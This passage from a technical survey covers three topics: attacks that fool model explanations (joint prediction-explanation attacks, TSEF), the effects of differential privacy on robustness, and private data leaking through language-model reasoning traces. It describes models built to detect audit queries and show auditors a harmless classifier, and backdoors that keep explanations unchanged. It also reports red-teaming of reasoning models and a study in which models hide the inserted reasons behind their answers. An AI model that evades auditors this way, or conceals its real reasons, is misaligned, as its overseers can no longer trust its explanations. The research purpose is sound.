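$$\ell_{\text{prd}}(f(x'), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{int}}(g(x'), m_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the attacker's chosen class $c_t$. The second is the squared difference between the explanation $g(x')$ and the map $m_t$ that the attacker wants the defender to see, which may be the explanation map for the unaltered image. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

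Both terms can be small at once because the attacker can choose where to cross the decision boundary. With the earlier score, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$, the boundary is a circle, and the gradient at (2, 0) gives all the weight to the first feature. Moving from there to (0.7, 0.7) changes the gradient to (1.4, 1.4), which splits the weight evenly. Moving to (0.99, 0) instead changes it to (1.98, 0), which keeps all the weight on the first feature. The score is about −0.02 at both points, so either move changes the prediction. An image has thousands of dimensions, which gives the attacker far more places to cross.

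Minimising the second term by gradient descent is difficult because the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. In many networks this second derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it is in the two-unit network, whose gradient is constant within each cell. Zhang and colleagues and Ghorbani and colleagues both avoided this problem by using a smooth approximation of the network while computing the attack.

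Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation method on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis, and report that an attacker could control both the prediction and the explanation. They attribute this to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that an explanation describes only part of what the model does, so the rest can change without the explanation showing it. The attacker in their tests knows the parameters of both the classifier and the explanation method. They argue that an attacker without this access could train a substitute model first, but they left that for later work. They also found that inputs designed to fool one kind of explanation method often failed to fool another.

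### When the model's owner is the attacker

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a different adversary, an owner who wants to hide a biased model from auditors. The owner leaves the inputs alone and builds a model with two parts:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Many of the artificial records that LIME and SHAP send to a model look nothing like real people. A lender's auditor might unknowingly query a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes training a random forest to recognise such records, so that a harmless classifier handles them while a biased one decides on real applicants. The auditor's explanation then describes the harmless classifier. In one test, a classifier predicted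 violent crime in American communities from the share of white residents, but the SHAP explanation ranked an unrelated feature as more important.

*SHLIME* (2025) describes a setting in which customers and regulators can only query the model. Training the model to resist altered inputs doesn't help them, because the dishonest party does the training. They have to change how they probe the model instead. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews several ways to do this, such as generating variations that resemble real records or discarding the ones that don't. These methods assume that the auditor computes the explanation. If the model's owner supplies it, the owner can explain a different, fairer-looking model, and work by Merrer and Trédan suggests that an auditor would need an impractical number of queries to notice.

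A dishonest supplier can use a backdoor to combine the two approaches. In an attack by Noppel and colleagues, a trigger added to the input changes the prediction but leaves the explanation the same as for the unaltered input. Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed such backdoors.

### TSEF and time-series classifiers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, applied the joint attack to signals such as heart recordings. A believable explanation of a heartbeat highlights one short stretch, such as the main spike. An ordinary attack changes every point a little. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one step of such an attack places importance outside the desired stretch, and the total grows in proportion to the number of points there. A recording from 17 motion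 sensors over 600 time steps has 10,200 values, so even tiny amounts add up to a blurred explanation. The theorem covers an attack that ignores the explanation, so it doesn't show that a joint attack must have the same problem.

Their attack, TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler), limits where it makes changes. It first learns a mask $M_t$ that picks out a few connected stretches of the signal $X$ where suppressing the values brings both goals closer. It then converts those stretches into frequencies with a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, strengthens or weakens each frequency with a filter $M_f$, and converts them back:

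$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(M_t \odot X) \odot M_f\big) + (1 - M_t) \odot X.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means value-by-value multiplication. The result is a smooth change in trend or rhythm instead of scattered noise. On SeqComb-MV, an artificial dataset, the full attack reached the chosen class for 79% of inputs, compared with 49% without the mask and 68% without the filter.

The attacker needs gradients from both the classifier and the explanation method, and can change each value by at most a tenth of the signal's range. This limit is fairly generous because, in a heart recording, the tall spike sets the range, so a change of that size could noticeably reshape the smaller waves.

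The table gives results for a transformer classifier explained by TimeX++, a time-series explanation method. The first number in each cell is the share of inputs classified as the attacker's chosen class. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the explanation picks out the reference region and equals 1 for a perfect match. For the first four datasets, the reference is the truly relevant part of the signal. For PAM (motion sensors) and Epilepsy (brain waves), it is the top tenth of the original explanation.

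| Dataset | Random noise | PGD, prediction only | ADV², adapted | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (artificial) | 1.4% / 0.786 | 84.6% / 0.258 | 79.5% / 0.617 | 84.8% / 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV (artificial) | 2.7% / 0.471 | 50.2% / 0.465 | 46.8% / 0.533 | 56.8% / 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV (artificial) | 9.0% / 0.452 | 74.5% / 0.484 | 73.5% / 0.630 | 78.9% / 0.661 |
| ECG (heartbeats) | 9.3% / 0.636 | 94.6% / 0.639 | 93.5% / 0.705 | 95.1% / 0.713 |
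| PAM | – | 59.7% / 0.696 | 58.5% / 0.820 | 61.4% / 0.876 |
| Epilepsy | – | 19.1% / 0.658 | 19.0% / 0.837 | 19.9% / 0.912 |

The difference between the attacks is clearest on the artificial dataset LowVar. The ordinary PGD attack badly distorts the explanation there, while TSEF changes just as many predictions and keeps the explanation close to its target. But on the other two artificial datasets and on ECG, the explanation matches the reference about as well after PGD as after harmless noise. A monitor using this measure would have missed PGD there too, so an attacker wouldn't need to make a special effort to preserve the explanation. The older joint attack also comes close to TSEF on several datasets.

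The Epilepsy row is weaker evidence than it looks, because four out of five attacks failed to change the prediction, and an explanation may match well partly because the attack failed. Wang and colleagues average the two scores separately and don't report the share of inputs on which an attack achieved both goals.

Integrated Gradients was harder to steer. On LowVar, TSEF reached the chosen class about as often, but the match was only 0.545. Access to the target system matters even more. Wang and colleagues designed the altered inputs on one classifier with its explanation method, then used them on a separately trained pair. About two thirds still reached the chosen class on LowVar, but the match fell to between 0.36 and 0.42. An odd explanation may therefore still reveal an attacker who cannot see the system's parameters.

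Wang and colleagues conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a robust prediction. A few counterexamples are enough to support that conclusion, and their results provide them. The study tested no detector and asked no doctors, so it can't show how often an attacker would get past a real monitor. The closest evidence about people is an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, which Baniecki and Biecek describe. Manipulated explanations of film-review classifications deceived many of the 140 crowd workers who saw them.

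### Explanations that change while the prediction holds

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, July 2026) looked for the opposite failure in classifiers that flag phishing links and malicious network traffic. Security analysts use SHAP values to decide which alerts to investigate. Rajhans and Khawarev used attacks that aimed only to change the label, and recorded how far the SHAP values moved as a side effect.

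The attacks on a small neural network used its gradients, and those on tree-based models used queries. One query attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time. Another, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. The robustness index (RI) in the table is the model's accuracy averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. XGBoost is a widely used boosted-tree model.

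| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, no attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | Explanation stability, ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.214 |
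| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

XGBoost models are vulnerable to Square Attack, which needs no gradient. They appear almost immune to ZOO only because their output is piecewise constant. ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes to the input, which usually leave the output unchanged, so the estimate is zero and gives the attack no direction.

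On phishing links, the gradient attacks on the neural network gave a misleading result. A single full-size step (RI 0.610) did more damage than ten steps of PGD (RI 0.725), which should be the stronger attack. PGD's ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. This limit seems to explain the result better than the study's own account, which assumes that ten such steps add up to 0.3. With larger steps, PGD did more damage than the single-step attack.

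The last column is the explanation stability index,

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar{D}(\epsilon)}{\bar{D}(\epsilon_{\max})}\, d\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{D}(\epsilon)$ is the average change in a SHAP value at budget $\epsilon$. From XGBoost's low scores, Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead the analyst. This is plausible, and the two-unit network does something similar, but the index can't establish it. Dividing by the largest change removes all information about size. If the SHAP values change by 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 in one model and by 1, 2 and 3 in another, both get the same score. A low score means that the change comes early, not that it is large. With the study's ten budgets, a change that reaches its full size at the smallest non-zero budget and then stops growing gives 1/18,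 or 0.056. That is exactly XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021.

Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that the index is relative. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scored as more stable than the random forest, which they call an artefact because XGBoost's SHAP values changed about ten times as much. The tenfold figure is itself unreliable, because XGBoost's values are in log-odds and the random forest's are in probabilities. A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025 and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.001.

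### Training models to keep their explanations steady

The usual defence against an outside attacker borrows the structure of adversarial training. In general form, the trainer adds a penalty for the largest change in the explanation that a small perturbation can cause:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|g_\theta(x_i + \delta) - g_\theta(x_i)\| \Big].$$

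According to Baniecki and Biecek, Chen and colleagues introduced robust attribution training of this kind for Integrated Gradients. Other methods smooth the model by penalising its curvature, or how fast its gradient changes. For the circular score, moving the input by 0.1 changes the gradient by 0.2, and halving the curvature would reduce that change to 0.1.

These methods defend against the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, which changes the explanation but not the prediction. They could backfire against a joint attack, because training a model to keep its explanation stable helps an attacker who wants the explanation unchanged, unless the prediction has also become harder to change. The lender's gradient, for example, stays exactly the same, so it cannot reveal the attack.

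One kind of training might protect both the prediction and the explanation. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Boopathy and colleagues report that penalizing changes in the explanation also made predictions more robust. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the explanation method on the inputs their joint attack produced. This narrowed the gap between prediction and explanation, though they claim only that it could make explanations more robust.

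There is less evidence that ordinary adversarial training makes explanations more stable. It tends to make the gradient small near training records, but a small gradient can still change direction, which can change how the features are ranked. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier findings that robust networks are easier to interpret, but those findings concerned attacks on predictions. Rajhans and Khawarev found that adversarial training raised XGBoost's robustness index on phishing links under Square Attack from 0.372 to 0.755, but they did not report explanation stability for the retrained models.

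A provider can also average the explanations from several methods, as Rieger and Hansen propose. This works against an attacker who has targeted only one of them, and Zhang and colleagues observed that attacks transfer poorly between methods, which suggests that fooling several at once is harder. An attacker who knows which methods are averaged could still add a term for each one to the attack's objective. Certified methods prove that no perturbation within a set limit can change the explanation by more than a given amount. Like the other stability defences, they would not by themselves stop an attack that leaves the explanation unchanged.

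Neither Wang and colleagues nor Rajhans and Khawarev measured privacy, so we can only guess how these defences affect leakage. Ben Hmida and colleagues linked sensitive explanations to membership leakage, which suggests that steadier explanations would expose fewer people. But Song and colleagues found that adversarial training protects predictions much better on training records than on new ones. If robust attribution training does the same for explanations, an attacker could slightly alter a record, request explanations for the original and altered versions, and guess that the record was in the training data if the explanations are similar.

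## Differential privacy and its effects on robustness and explanations

Unlike most of the defences described so far, which only reduce leakage, differential privacy sets a limit on it for training records. It does this by adding randomness to training, which also affects the model's decision boundary and gradients. The randomness can therefore change how easily an attacker fools the model and what an explanation shows.

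### What the guarantee covers

A training algorithm $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

In this section, $\epsilon$ always means this privacy parameter and never the size of an adversarial change.

For membership inference, let $S$ be the set of models that would lead an attacker to guess "member". The inequality limits the true-positive rate to $e^{\epsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 2$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.74% of members. With $\epsilon = 8$, $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing at the same false-positive rate.

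The term $\delta$ allows for rare failures, which can expose a record completely. An algorithm that published each record in full with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would satisfy the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.0001$. On a dataset of 10,000 people, it would expose one person on average, so $\delta$ should be well below one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee holds against very strong attackers. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced DP-SGD, the standard private training method. Its analysis allows for an attacker who controls all the other training records and sees every intermediate update, although most providers release only the finished model. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) measured much less leakage in realistic settings than the theory permits. This gap may explain how Liu and colleagues nearly stopped a membership attack with $\epsilon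 = 200{,}000$.

### One step of DP-SGD

DP-SGD changes gradient descent in two ways. For each record in a random batch of size $B$, it computes the gradient of the loss, $g_i$, and shortens it if it is longer than a clipping bound $C$. It then adds random noise to the sum before updating the parameters $\theta$ with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \sigma C\,\xi\right).$$

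Here $\xi$ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose the lender trains on two past customers who both had the figures (2, 1). One defaulted, as the model expects, so the gradient for the two weights and the constant is small, (−0.013, −0.007, −0.007). The other repaid, although the model gave a 99.3% probability of default, so the gradient is much larger, (1.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a length of 2.43. A clipping bound of 1 leaves the first gradient unchanged and shrinks the second to (0.82, 0.41, 0.41).

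In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained on the MNIST digits with a clipping norm of $C = 1$, a noise multiplier of $\sigma = 1.3$ and batches of 256. One record could therefore move the average gradient by at most 1/256, or 0.0039, while the noise in each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.0051. Privacy loss accumulates with each update, and after about 11,700 updates the total was below $\epsilon = 5$.

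Clipping most reduces the influence of records that the model fits poorly, which often belong to small groups. Private training may therefore give the least accurate decisions to members of these groups, who have the most to gain from privacy. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, describes this uneven clipping as the main reason private training widens accuracy gaps between groups.

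### Explanations of a private model

A provider can compute anything from a differentially private model without weakening the guarantee. Any set of explanations corresponds to the set of models that would produce them, and the inequality covers every set of models. This property, called post-processing, applies to input gradients, and to LIME if its artificial records don't depend on private data. Oksuz and colleagues credit Patel and colleagues with making the argument explicit for explanations.

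An explanation produced by post-processing can still help an attacker. If the guarantee limits an attacker to finding 0.74% of members and an attack on predictions finds 0.2%, using the explanation as well could raise that to 0.5%.

The argument fails if the explanation method reads private data again. Suppose the lender's model is private, but its SHAP reports compare each applicant with the exact average of 1,000 customers, whose average debt is 1. An attacker with a debt of 2 gets a SHAP value of 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. Another customer then joins, the lender updates the average but not the model, and the attacker's value falls to 2.997. The attacker can infer that the average rose by about 0.001 and multiply this by 1,001 to find that the new customer's debt is 1 above the old average, or 2. Counterfactual methods such as NICE can leak more directly, because they copy values from real records.

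Patel and colleagues protect this reference data separately. A local explanation is often a small linear model, which a provider can fit with noise, much as it would the main model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this formally protects the data used to fit the explanation, but not the applicant whose decision it explains.

The privacy losses add up here too. In the simplest accounting, 100 explanations at $\epsilon = 0.1$ each give a total $\epsilon$ of 10. Reusing an old explanation adds no privacy loss, because it is post-processing, but the explanation may not suit the new applicant. The noise can also overwhelm the explanation, as it did when Toma and Kikuchi tested DPGD-Explain. Cresswell adds that a randomised method gives the same person a different explanation each time, which makes it hard to believe that any of them is the real reason.

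### Why private models can be easier to fool

Tursynbek and colleagues compared networks trained on MNIST with and without differential privacy. On unaltered test images, the ordinary network was 99.1% accurate and the private one 96.5%. Under a 40-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 80.4% and the private one's to 60.9%, widening the gap from 2.6 to 19.5 percentage points. The private network was also less robust to non-adversarial changes. On brightened images it was 27.6% accurate, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network.

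The decision boundary had moved closer to the test images, with the average Euclidean distance falling 16%, from 1.97 to 1.65. The paper reports an 11% drop on CIFAR-10, but those distances are suspect. The largest change to any pixel averages 0.268, while the Euclidean length averages 0.178, and the first can't exceed the second if both use the same units.

All the distances are also estimates that treat the boundary as straight, and they may be less accurate for the private network because private training made it less smooth. Tursynbek and colleagues measured how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the input moves, and the largest value was about 100 times as high in the private MNIST network as in the non-private one. They used only test images, so the results don't show whether private training reduced the difference in distance between members and non-members that a membership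 attack depends on.

A linear image classifier can show how noise produces this weakness. Suppose 400 background pixels are black in every training image. Ordinary training never changes their weights, because a pixel value of zero makes the weight's gradient zero. DP-SGD adds noise to those weights at every update. With the MNIST settings and a learning rate of 0.05, each weight typically drifts by 0.027, which makes no difference on a normal image. But an attacker who changes each of these pixels by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the score by about 0.9, while random changes of the same size would typically move it by only 0.055.

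*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) explains the same effect theoretically in small neural networks. The noise makes the network learn patterns unrelated to the class, and the weights grow as training continues, so the same alteration to an input changes the output more.

### Private models that only look robust

A gradient attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If the lender multiplies its three parameters by 100, the decision boundary does not move and is still at distance 1 from the refused applicant. But the applicant's score is now 500, the probability rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot start. Researchers call this gradient masking.

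Tursynbek and colleagues found that, with large clipping bounds, the accuracy of their private networks stopped falling as a single-step attack grew stronger. They took this as evidence that noise can sometimes improve robustness. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, checked whether the improvement was real. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST, and on one of them PGD stalled after about ten steps when the noise and clipping bound were both large.

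They then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels. It starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. The table shows results for the network on which PGD had stalled. The last column gives results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses gradients.

| Training | Boundary Attack success, change up to 1 | Boundary Attack success, change up to 2 | Change needed to fool every image |
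|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 83.2% | 1.20 |
| Private, $\sigma = 1.3$, $C = 1$ | 21.6% | 70.9% | 1.37 |
| Private, $\sigma = 1.3$, $C = 10$ | 86.9% | 99.9% | 0.45 |
| Private, $\sigma = 2$, $C = 10$ | 98.3% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Private, $\sigma = 2$, $C = 5$ | 95.3% | 99.7% | 1.34 |

The last model is the clearest case of masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack suggests that it is slightly more robust than the ordinary network, but the Boundary Attack fools it five times as often. Most of its gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. (Cresswell cites the rise from 19% to 95% as an increase in membership inference, which would mean that differential privacy had failed at its own job. The figures actually describe evasion.)

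An attacker can also avoid masked gradients by creating adversarial examples on another model. Boenisch and colleagues found that such examples transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than in the other direction. An attacker with similar public data could therefore train an ordinary substitute, create adversarial examples on it, and use them against the private model.

The two rows with $\sigma = 1.3$ have the same privacy guarantee, because the noise grows in proportion to the clipping bound. Yet the Boundary Attack's success rate at the smaller distance is 21.6% in one and 86.9% in the other, a difference too large for privacy alone to explain.

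### How far tuning removes the conflict

When clipping shortens every gradient to length $C$, the size of an update depends only on the product of $C$ and the learning rate. Multiplying either by ten makes both the signal and the noise in each update ten times as large, without changing $\epsilon$. Boenisch and colleagues varied the clipping bound, while Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, rescaled every gradient to the same length and varied the learning rate.

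The experiment used CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 2$ and a network pretrained on public images. The attack was 20-step PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Learning rate | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Private | 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Private | 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |
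| Ordinary | 1/16 | 94.3% | 79.6% |
| Ordinary | 1/2 | 94.6% | 55.9% |

Private training can severely reduce robustness if developers tune the learning rate for accuracy on normal images, as they usually do. The private model's robustness is then 27.0%, compared with 55.9% for the ordinary model. If developers tune the learning rate for robustness instead, the two models are about equally robust, though the private one is 5 points less accurate on normal images.

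PGD follows gradients, so gradient masking may have inflated these figures. Masking seems unlikely to explain the robust private model, which came from small updates, whereas the masked models came from large clipping bounds. Bu and Zhang make the more striking claim that a private model beat a non-private one by 16 points under a stronger attack, but that result depends heavily on how they tuned the non-private model. In the table, the best private and best non-private results differ by 1.5 points.

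Their theory supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments do. It considers a linear classifier with fixed weights that learns only its constant term. Records of one class vary more than those of the other, and in ordinary training their larger gradients move the boundary away from its most robust position. Clipping makes the gradients more equal, so private training can stop at that position. But if clipping makes them all equal in size, they balance wherever the boundary is, and training has no particular tendency to move towards the robust position. Fixing the weights also leaves out the damage in the background-pixel example, where noise builds up in the weights.

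Public pretraining matters because the network starts with useful features and has less to learn from the private records. Developers can privately fine-tune large language models in the same way. But experiments on digits and ten-class photographs don't show how private fine-tuning would affect text-based attacks.

### Noise that certifies robustness

Other work uses the mathematics of differential privacy to protect predictions instead of training records. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues add noise to the input of a finished model and average the results. The definition then applies to two versions of one image instead of two training datasets. If no small alteration can change the probability of any output by more than a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, the leading class keeps at least $e^{-\epsilon}$ of its probability, and no other class's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$.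 If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, their ratio is 8, so the decision cannot change as long as $e^{2\epsilon}$ is below 8, or $\epsilon$ is below about 1.04.

Later work, known as randomized smoothing, gives a tighter result for normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the two most likely classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no change shorter than

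$$r = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the decision, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For $s = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from many noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with high confidence.

Bu and Zhang stress that this does not protect the privacy of people in the training data. Someone could train the model without any privacy protection, let it memorize every record and still certify its predictions this way.

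### Combining private and robust training

To get both differential privacy and robustness, a developer has to train on altered copies of each record without giving that record more influence. If DP-SGD clipped the original and four copies separately, one person could contribute up to $5C$ to the sum, and the same guarantee would need five times the noise. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) averages the gradients of all the versions before clipping, so the person's contribution stays within $C$ and the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

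DP-CERT uses noisy or adversarial copies of records in training and applies randomized smoothing afterwards. In experiments, ordinary DP-SGD was not enough for strong certificates, and DP-CERT correctly certified up to 2.5 times as many CIFAR-10 images as the best earlier method with the same privacy guarantee. It is also simpler than earlier methods, which needed extra components such as a network that rebuilds the inputs. It still takes a lot of computation, because DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every record and each copy adds another.

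Accuracy usually falls even when the privacy accounting works. In experiments by Tursynbek and colleagues, private training alone lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.3% to 70.1%. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Hayes and colleagues in which models generalized worse when DP-SGD was combined with adversarial training. Some of this drop in accuracy may be unavoidable. According to *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022), earlier theory shows that learning a linear decision boundary both privately and robustly takes more data than doing either alone.

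Adversarial training made membership inference easier in experiments by Song and colleagues, so methods that combine it with differential privacy also need evidence that they still protect privacy. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) evaluates an existing method, DP-Adv, and reports that it protected privacy about as well as differentially private training alone. This evidence is experimental, and the paper acknowledges that the method still needs a rigorous privacy analysis.

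### Explanations and advice from a noisy model

The noise that helps an attacker can also appear in an explanation. In the example with 400 background pixels, a gradient map would show random speckles where an ordinary model's map might be blank. Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the speckles, because those pixels are black. The speckled map is still correct, because changing those pixels does change the private model's output. An explanation that is harder to read may therefore be an accurate description of a worse model.

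Studies that report lower explanation quality do not always separate these two effects. Saifullah and colleagues, cited by Cresswell, found that DP-SGD severely reduced the fidelity of explanations across many network designs and types of data. Fidelity should mean agreement with the model being explained, so this would be a failure of the explanation and not only of the model. This may be because LIME and similar methods fit a simple approximation around each input, which works less well if private training has made the model less smooth. Liu and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps lost quality, but this could come from the model itself, since their private network was also less accurate.

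Recourse can also fail when a lender retrains, because the noise differs each time, even on the same data. Suppose the refused applicant follows the original advice by reducing the debt from 2 to 0.33, which brings the score to zero. Meanwhile, the lender retrains privately, and the weights change from 3 and 4 to 2.5 and 4.2, with a constant of −4.6. The applicant's new score is 0.43, so the lender refuses again. A lender could honour its earlier advice for a fixed period, or recommend a larger reduction to allow for the noise, which would make the advice harder to follow.

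## Reasoning traces of language models as explanations that leak

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. It generates the answer from both the prompt and the trace. Users often read the trace as an explanation of the answer.

The private data at risk here is usually information that a user, a company or a software tool has put into the model's context, meaning all the text the model reads before it replies. In most of the earlier cases, the data at risk was training data. Differentially private training doesn't protect information in the context, just as it doesn't protect the applicant described in a SHAP report.

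Suppose the lender runs a chat assistant with the refused applicant's file in its context, and a landlord asks why the loan fell through. In its reasoning trace, the assistant might mention a debt of 2 and one late payment, then conclude that a landlord has no right to know this. It declines to explain and reveals neither number in its answer, but anyone who can read the trace learns both.

### How far a trace explains the answer

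A reasoning trace is text generated by the model, whereas a gradient is computed from the model's parameters by a fixed formula. The trace therefore explains the model's answer only to the extent that the answer depends on it.

Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence in *Leaky Thoughts* by editing traces. They gave a model a user profile containing, for example, the word "Female", let it reason, changed the word to "Woman" throughout the trace, and then let it answer. Most models tended to use the profile's wording, and the edit affected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B least. The test covered only gender and phone numbers, and it shows where a model copies a detail from but not why the model shares it.

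*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into traces. One example was an instruction to the model to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because it hated humans. The paper reports that such text influences answers but that models' explanations to the user do not disclose this. A trace can therefore affect a decision even if the model takes the facts from the prompt, and the explanation may leave out the real reason.

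An unfaithful trace can leak as much as a faithful one. A correct phone number in the trace exposes its owner whether or not it influenced the answer.

### How often traces contain private details

Green and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, eight of them reasoning models, as personal assistants. Each prompt contained one of 20 invented user profiles, a task such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and a request for one of the profile's 26 details. Age, for instance, is relevant to a medical appointment but not to a restaurant booking. The researchers instructed the reasoning models to replace personal details in their traces with placeholders.

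The models rarely used placeholders, which appeared in 0.2% to 5.4% of traces, while real details appeared in 19% to 78%. DeepSeek-R1 avoided inappropriate disclosure in 95% of its answers, but 49% of its traces contained personal details. These two figures are not directly comparable, because sharing a detail in the answer was sometimes correct, while writing it in the trace always broke the instructions. The details ranged from social security numbers to favourite foods, so some leaks were much more harmful than others.

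Green and colleagues examined 100 leaking traces and 100 leaking answers and found that traces and answers leaked for different reasons. In about three quarters of the trace leaks, the model simply recalled the data. For example, when asked about the user's age, it began by writing down the age. In 40% of the answer leaks, the most common case, the model misjudged what the situation allowed. In another 9%, it kept reasoning inside the answer.

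Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, studied leaks of other people's records. In scenarios that included a hospital portal and a tax office, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) contained three invented records and a rule that users could see only their own. Across four families of reasoning models, 3% to 49% of complete replies exposed protected information in the trace but not in the answer. These percentages approximate how much leakage showing the trace adds to showing the answer alone.

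Turning reasoning on can therefore reduce leaks in the answers while increasing leaks in the output as a whole. For Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that leaked fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked in the trace, the answer or both. Apertus 8B got worse on both measures, with leaks rising from 69% to 79% of answers and reaching 87% of replies once traces were counted. Gemma 4 31B exposed records in only 3% of replies, so high leakage is not inevitable.

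Assistants that combine information from several tools can also infer private facts that no single tool revealed. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested four models on 1,000 such tasks. Turning on reasoning lowered the average leakage rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%. For GLM-5.1, however, the rate was higher in reasoning traces (89.8%) than in final answers (82.7%).

### Whether longer reasoning leaks more

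Green and colleagues lengthened traces by inserting phrases such as "But, wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. Lengthening traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens (short pieces of text) increased the share containing private details by 12 percentage points on average. Answers became about 10 points more private, partly because the models shared less overall. Two of the three models also withheld more details that they should have shared. The inserted phrases prompt a model to reconsider its last decision, so some of this withholding may come from their wording rather than the added length.

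*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern. The researchers gave six models a personal detail, told them not to repeat such details, and then asked for it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average leakage from 52% to 86%. But the step-by-step prompt also included instructions to recall the earlier conversation and give a final answer in a fixed format, so part of the increase may have come from pressing the models harder for the detail.

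In a separate test with different limits on reasoning length, leakage in most models rose as soon as any reasoning was allowed and then levelled off. The exception was OpenAI's o3, whose leakage rose from almost zero to 53% as the limit increased from 138 to 1,035 tokens, apparently because short limits cut off its replies. The results are compatible with those of Green and colleagues, since a model that already leaks over 90% of the time can't leak much more often.

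### What adversarial prompts add

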